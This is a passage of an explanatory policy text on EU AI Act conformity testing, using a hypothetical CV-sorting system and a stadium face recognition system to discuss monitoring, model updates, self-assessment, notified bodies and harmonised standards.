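Much of this monitoring is a search for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in what counts as a correct answer. The provider can often detect a change in the inputs without judging any applications. It can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting the rate for each type of application by that type's new share, as with the balanced test set. In that example, the sorter wrongly rejected 20% of suitable applicants who sent scans and 2% of the others. If more people apply by photographing a printed CV and the share of scans rises from 2% to 10%, the expected overall rate rises from about 2.4% to 3.8%, which exceeds the 3% limit even though the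 sorter has not changed.

The right answers can also change while the applications look the same. If a warehouse buys self-driving forklifts, a forklift licence may stop mattering. The provider can find this out only from people who know the job. It therefore needs several kinds of check:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 200 fixed applications every night | A change in the model or its settings | Any change in the applicants or the jobs |
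| Count file types, languages and jobs every week | A change in the inputs | A change in what makes someone suitable |
| Track the share of applicants invited | A sudden change of any kind | Errors that cancel each other out |
| Reread a random sample of rejections | Wrongful rejections | Small increases |

The last check is essential because the employer sees how invited applicants perform but learns nothing more about the people it rejected. It is also slow. Suppose recruiters reread 1,200 rejections a year, which takes 100 hours. If the sorter wrongly rejects 2% of suitable applicants, the recruiters should find about 6 mistakes, or about 12 if the rate doubles to 4%. An alarm set at 11 mistakes would go off in about 4% of years even if the rate had not changed, and would miss the doubling more than a third of the time. Sampling more heavily from borderline decisions would help.

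Monitoring a single system may not be enough if other systems depend on it. In another example by Schnurr, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risks before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions where relevant.

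Monitoring can also uncover a serious incident, which the provider must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so the provider might have to report evidence that the sorter illegally discriminates against disabled applicants. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. In practice, it should save the faulty version before repairing it.

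### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies even if the same customer keeps using the system. An employer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the testing duties.

Schnurr considers the retailer's move to staff promotions and video analysis likely to be substantial, and adds four less obvious variants. Schnurr leaves these open, so the answers below are one plausible reading:

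| Change | Could the provider plan for it in the first assessment? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses the system for all its vacancies | Yes, but only by testing those jobs from the start |
| The employer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Yes, with limits on overall and group error rates |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off | Yes, if the software allows only settings within a tested range |
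| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Perhaps, if the plan sets the tests that a new model must pass |

Schnurr points out that the provider can choose strategically how much to include in the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more testing at the start but allows more changes later. For example, the sorter's provider could let customers set the cut-off anywhere between two values, but it would have to show that the sorter meets its limits at both values and at several points between them.

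### A new language model inside the sorter

Suppose the supplier of the language model offers a new version and will withdraw the old one. Before switching, the provider should run both versions on the past year's 20,000 applications. If they disagree on 600, one recruiter can read those in 50 hours. Suppose the old version rejected 80 suitable applicants. The new version accepts 50 of them but rejects 30 other suitable applicants whom the old one had accepted. It therefore rejects 60 in total, and the share of suitable applicants rejected falls from 2% to 1.5%.

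This looks like an improvement. But if 20 of the 30 newly rejected applicants had returned from parental leave, the update would have improved the average and introduced possible discrimination. The comparison also cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. The provider therefore has to repeat most of the original tests:

| Test | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces with the model | Rerun automatically | The new model may format its answers differently |
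| Branch coverage of the ordinary code | Keep the old result | The code has not changed |
| 1,500 suitable applicants | Repeat with fresh applications | The old result describes another model |
| Pairs of CVs for disability and names | Repeat in full | A better average can hide new unequal treatment |
| Error rates by group | Repeat | The mistakes may affect different people |
| Poor scans and unfamiliar employers | Repeat | Higher accuracy on clean CVs does not guarantee robustness |
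| Hidden instructions and other attacks | Repeat, with new attempts | The new model may have different weaknesses |
| Planted errors with recruiters | Repeat if the mistakes or explanations look different | More convincing explanations may make mistakes harder to notice |

The provider needs these results to answer the legal question of whether the change is substantial. If the first assessment did not plan for the new model and the tests show that the sorter no longer meets a requirement, the change is substantial, and the provider cannot release the sorter in that state anyway. If accuracy improves and the sorter passes every test, it is less clear whether the change "affected" compliance. A cautious provider would carry out a new assessment, which providers of recruitment systems do themselves.

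The provider could have avoided this doubt by describing the update in advance. A convincing plan would name the supplier, state that the sorter's purpose will not change, list the tests above with their limits and sample sizes, and say who approves the result and what happens after a failure. A sentence reserving the right to replace the model would probably not be enough, because there would be nothing to examine in the first assessment. The provider must also use the instructions for use to tell customers about changes it has determined in advance.

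It is unclear whether an authority would accept such a plan for a model that did not exist at the first assessment. Article 43(4) expressly protects predetermined changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The sorter does not learn by itself, so its provider would have to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general definition of substantial modification. According to Schnurr, the AI Office is preparing guidelines on the term.

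The supplier's timetable may be a bigger problem than the law. Finding 1,500 fresh suitable applicants takes about 1,250 hours, or more than three weeks for ten full-time recruiters. If the supplier withdrew the old model with two weeks' notice, the provider would have to switch the sorter off or run a model it had not finished testing. The contract should therefore give enough notice for the full tests and a second attempt.

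## Who checks the tests: standards, self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling the sorter under the high-risk rules, its provider needs a file of test plans, signed reports and error rates. For recruitment systems, the provider itself decides whether this evidence is good enough. The Act requires an independent notified body only for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require one, such as many medical devices.

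### How self-assessment works

The Act calls self-assessment "internal control". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider must:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements;
3. verify that the development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

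Annex VI does not require the person who carries out the assessment to be independent of the developers, and it does not require anyone to repeat the tests. A careful provider would choose someone who did not build the system and give that person the power to stop its sale.

Suppose the sorter rejects 40 of the 1,500 suitable applicants in its main test. The plan allows 33, so the sorter fails. The developers reread the 40 applications and decide that eight of the applicants were unsuitable. That leaves 32 wrongful rejections among 1,492 suitable applicants, and the sorter passes. Each of the eight corrections may be right, but the developers looked only for labelling mistakes that counted against the sorter. Recruiters had also labelled about 6,000 applicants unsuitable, and if some of those labels were wrong, the sorter may have rejected suitable people whom the test never counted. An independent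 checker would insist on rereading applications from both groups.

### Which systems need an outside assessment

The following table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* with the new paragraph 3 that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, exams, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
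| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. The biometric systems in question identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. If such a system needs a notified body and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

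The sorter's provider cannot choose assessment by a notified body, because Article 43 requires self-assessment for recruitment systems. The provider could still pay an outside company to repeat its tests, which the Act does not require, and an employer might trust the results more.

### What a notified body can demand

Suppose a company sells a football stadium a face recognition system that alerts guards to banned fans. It applies to a notified body of its choice, submits its technical file and quality management documents, and declares that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body three main powers over the evidence:

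- **Data:** It can get full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires.
- **Tests:** It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **Model:** It can examine the trained model and its parameters, but only as a last resort. All other reasonable means must have failed, and the notified body must give reasons for its request.

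Repeating a provider's test on a smaller scale has limited value for a notified body. If the provider tested 2,995 visitors who were not banned and had no false alarms, it can rule out a false alarm rate of 0.1% or more at 95% confidence. In a crowd of 20,000, that rate would mean 20 false alarms. If the notified body then tests 300 people without a false alarm, it can rule out only a rate of 1% or more from its own results, or 200 false alarms in the same crowd. The notified body would probably learn more by testing conditions that the provider left out, such as an evening match in the rain, or by checking how the provider chose its 2,995 visitors.

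Access to the model is harder to get if the model belongs to a supplier. The provider's written agreement with the supplier under Article 25 should therefore also cover requests from a notified body.

The notified body issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements, and otherwise explains its refusal. If the training data fall short, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, so the provider has good reason to have the data checked early.

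After the system goes on sale, the notified body audits the provider periodically, may run additional tests during these audits, and must assess any change that could affect compliance. It also decides whether a change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider of the sorter, by contrast, decides alone whether replacing the language model requires a new assessment.

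If the stadium system runs on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, however, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment. It must delegate the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

### Products with their own safety laws

The maker of a medical device or toy follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped these procedures and found that many differ fundamentally from the one in Annex VII of the AI Act. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment companies.

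Some procedures examine the product but not the manufacturer's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining only the product is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably, because the outcome depends heavily on how the manufacturer handles unexpected changes. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment added an assessment of quality management but deleted the notified body's powers over data, tests and models. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this deletion could let some assessors approve a product without testing its AI. The European Parliament and Council kept the notified body's powers and added the quality management assessment and periodic audits.

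The Act also leaves a gap for custom-made medical devices. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment, and the EU's medical device rules exempt most custom-made devices from this, even some in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill a patient. The AI in such software is not high-risk under this route, so its maker has no duty to test it under Article 9.

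Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When a product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers can do this only if they also follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. For AI, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts the text. National standards bodies and members of the public comment on the draft in an enquiry. After the standards organisations adopt the standard, the Commission checks whether it fulfils the request and reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

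Once a standard is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and a draft standard does not create it. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission also said that it had judged the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. Following ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not create the presumption either.

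The main standards relevant to testing are at very different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including testing | Draft for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, -2 and -3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and -5 | Accuracy and robustness | Projects begun on 4 August 2026 |
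| prEN 18282, 18283 and 18284 | Cybersecurity, bias and data sets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The July entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the accuracy project in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and has a separate entry for robustness.

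EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life, linked especially to Article 17. The standard can help the sorter's provider show that it has proper test procedures, but not that the sorter is accurate enough.

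A standard that covers only Article 17 does not let the stadium system's provider assess its own system. Article 43 allows this only with standards that cover the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If the high-risk rules already applied, the provider would need a notified body to assess the system.

The October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If the provider limited wrongful rejections to 10% and the sorter achieved 8%, the sorter would pass verification but might fail validation, because 10% may be too lax for choosing whom to interview.

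### Standards without pass marks

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft standard closest to the testing duties in Article 9. Its testing clause covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but under its scope it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the final version keeps this approach, one provider could accept 3% wrongful rejections and another 6% under the same standard, though each would have to justify its limit.

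The Commission's Joint Research Centre anticipated this in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* notes that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and recommends general requirements that make providers justify their choices. This approach is reasonable because an acceptable error rate depends on the use, but that does not explain why standards could not set limits for common uses, or at least minimum sample sizes and confidence levels. Aviation and car safety standards grade the rigour of testing without setting one error rate for every component.

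The accuracy standard could still fill part of this gap. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. A standard that broad seems unlikely to include a pass mark for CV-sorting systems.

The timing of the accuracy standard is uncertain too. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to reach the enquiry stage around December 2026 to be ready for the recruitment rules in December 2027. Until the standards are ready, providers can use official guidance, such as the conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. The guide is not legally binding and creates no presumption of conformity.

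### The complaint about closed drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argues that the public should know who writes these standards because they have legal effects and can affect fundamental rights.

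The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity that needs industry's technical expertise, and that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude the companies that make AI systems. It noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry and that the Commission can refuse to cite the final text. It also pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

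The questionnaire is weak evidence that the committee is balanced. The committee's member list does not show professional affiliations, and a head count does not show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The European Commission reports that the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations it funds still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Publishing members' affiliations would let outsiders check the claim of balance without excluding any company from the committee.

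The Commission accepts that standards form part of EU law once they are cited, and that it must then disclose them. By its reasoning, it must now disclose EN 18286, but not the minutes or experts' comments on drafts. An employer or trade union can therefore learn what the standard requires but may be unable to find out who argued for a weaker version.

The attempt to speed up the work made participation a larger issue. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures from October 2025 meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six badly delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version.

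CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary, and note that the working groups and the public can still comment on every draft. But if a comment exposed a serious weakness in a testing clause, providers might be able to rely on the weak version until it was replaced. The Commission's review before citation would then be the main safeguard. The Commission does examine the committee's work critically, and its interim review in February 2025 found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together.

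### The dispute over the delay

The European Parliament and Council defended postponing the high-risk rules, arguing that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. A provider that built its test procedures in 2026 might also have had to rebuild them once the standards appeared.

Applicants lose out too. The sorter rejects 5% of 4,000 suitable applicants a year. If the Act's testing duties had led the provider to reduce this to 3%, 80 more people a year would have got an interview, or about 107 at a single employer over the 16-month postponement. This assumes that the provider would have chosen the 3% limit and that an authority would have enforced it, neither of which was certain in August 2026.

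In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to the delay for a different reason. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment mostly cosmetic, and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. The amendment removed some AI components from the high-risk class and simplified documents for smaller companies, but it left the core testing duties for recruitment systems unchanged. A provider that finds those duties too demanding in 2026 will therefore face nearly the same problem in 2027.

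### Should providers mark their own tests?

The sorter's provider chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough. An honest provider can do all this well, but carelessness at any step can make a weak product look safe.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise self-assessment mainly because it happens only once. Under Annex VII, a notified body returns to audit the provider, but Annex VI, which covers self-assessment, has no equivalent. They consider continuing surveillance essential because an AI system can get worse in use, and whether a provider follows its own procedures can be seen only over time. Their employer's field would grow if more systems needed outside assessment, but the weakness they describe is plain from the two annexes.

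One argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows the product and how it is used. A notified body that knows little about warehouse work may be no better than the provider at choosing a threshold for packers. Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too, since the provider selects and pays them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised these contractual ties. Outside assessment therefore makes bad tests harder to hide, but it does not guarantee that a provider's tests are adequate.

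Another defence is that market surveillance and liability hold providers accountable after sale. Authorities can investigate a system and order its provider to correct it or withdraw it from the market. The European Parliament and Council clarified how equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through these authorities, which could help those bodies investigate a complaint about the sorter. Jacobs and colleagues stress that a CE marking does not protect a company from product liability.

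These controls are weaker for the sorter than for a machine that injures people. A rejected applicant seldom knows that the sorter made a mistake, so they may never complain. EU product liability law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost only the chance of a job would need another legal basis, such as equality law. Random inspections would help, but an authority that examined 2% of systems each year would still leave about 90% unexamined after five years.

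The Act allows a compromise, because the European Commission can extend the notified body's procedure, "or parts thereof", to recruitment and the other uses that now rely on self-assessment. It must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could, for example, introduce periodic audits without requiring every provider to get a certificate before sale. That would answer the main criticism by Jacobs and colleagues at a lower cost than a full outside assessment.

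### Capacity and cost

The delays in setting up assessment arrangements are indirect evidence that capacity is short, but they do not show how many assessments notified bodies could handle or how much they would charge. The European Parliament and Council state that the delays have made the cost burden on companies heavier than expected.

The amendment is meant to increase capacity by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, provided they have passed certain checks of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, their power to assess AI is temporary and lasts 18 months from July 2026, but the article itself gives only the application deadline. If the power does end then, it will expire about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin,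 and any body still waiting for designation would be unable to assess the AI.

Designation also depends on expertise. A new annex lists codes for products, biometric systems and AI technologies, with separate codes for images, text, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. A body designated for face recognition may therefore need a further designation to assess a system built on a language model. This protects providers from unqualified assessors but could leave few bodies able to assess systems that need an unusual combination of codes.

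The technology association VDE, which has a commercial interest in testing and certification, says that prEN 18285 will set out assessment phases, the evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of provider and assessor. Consistent methods would save some work by making notified bodies less likely to demand different tests for the same system.

Checking a test can also take far less time than repeating it. An auditor could have two recruiters reread a random sample of 150 applications from the sorter's original test, which would take 25 hours, whereas repeating the test with fresh applications would take another 1,250. If the recruiters agreed with every original label, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the labels were wrong. But the sample would have only about a 15% chance of including any of the eight applications that the developers relabelled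 after the sorter failed. The auditor should therefore also ask for a log of every label that changed after the sorter made its decision, and have the recruiters reread all of those applications.
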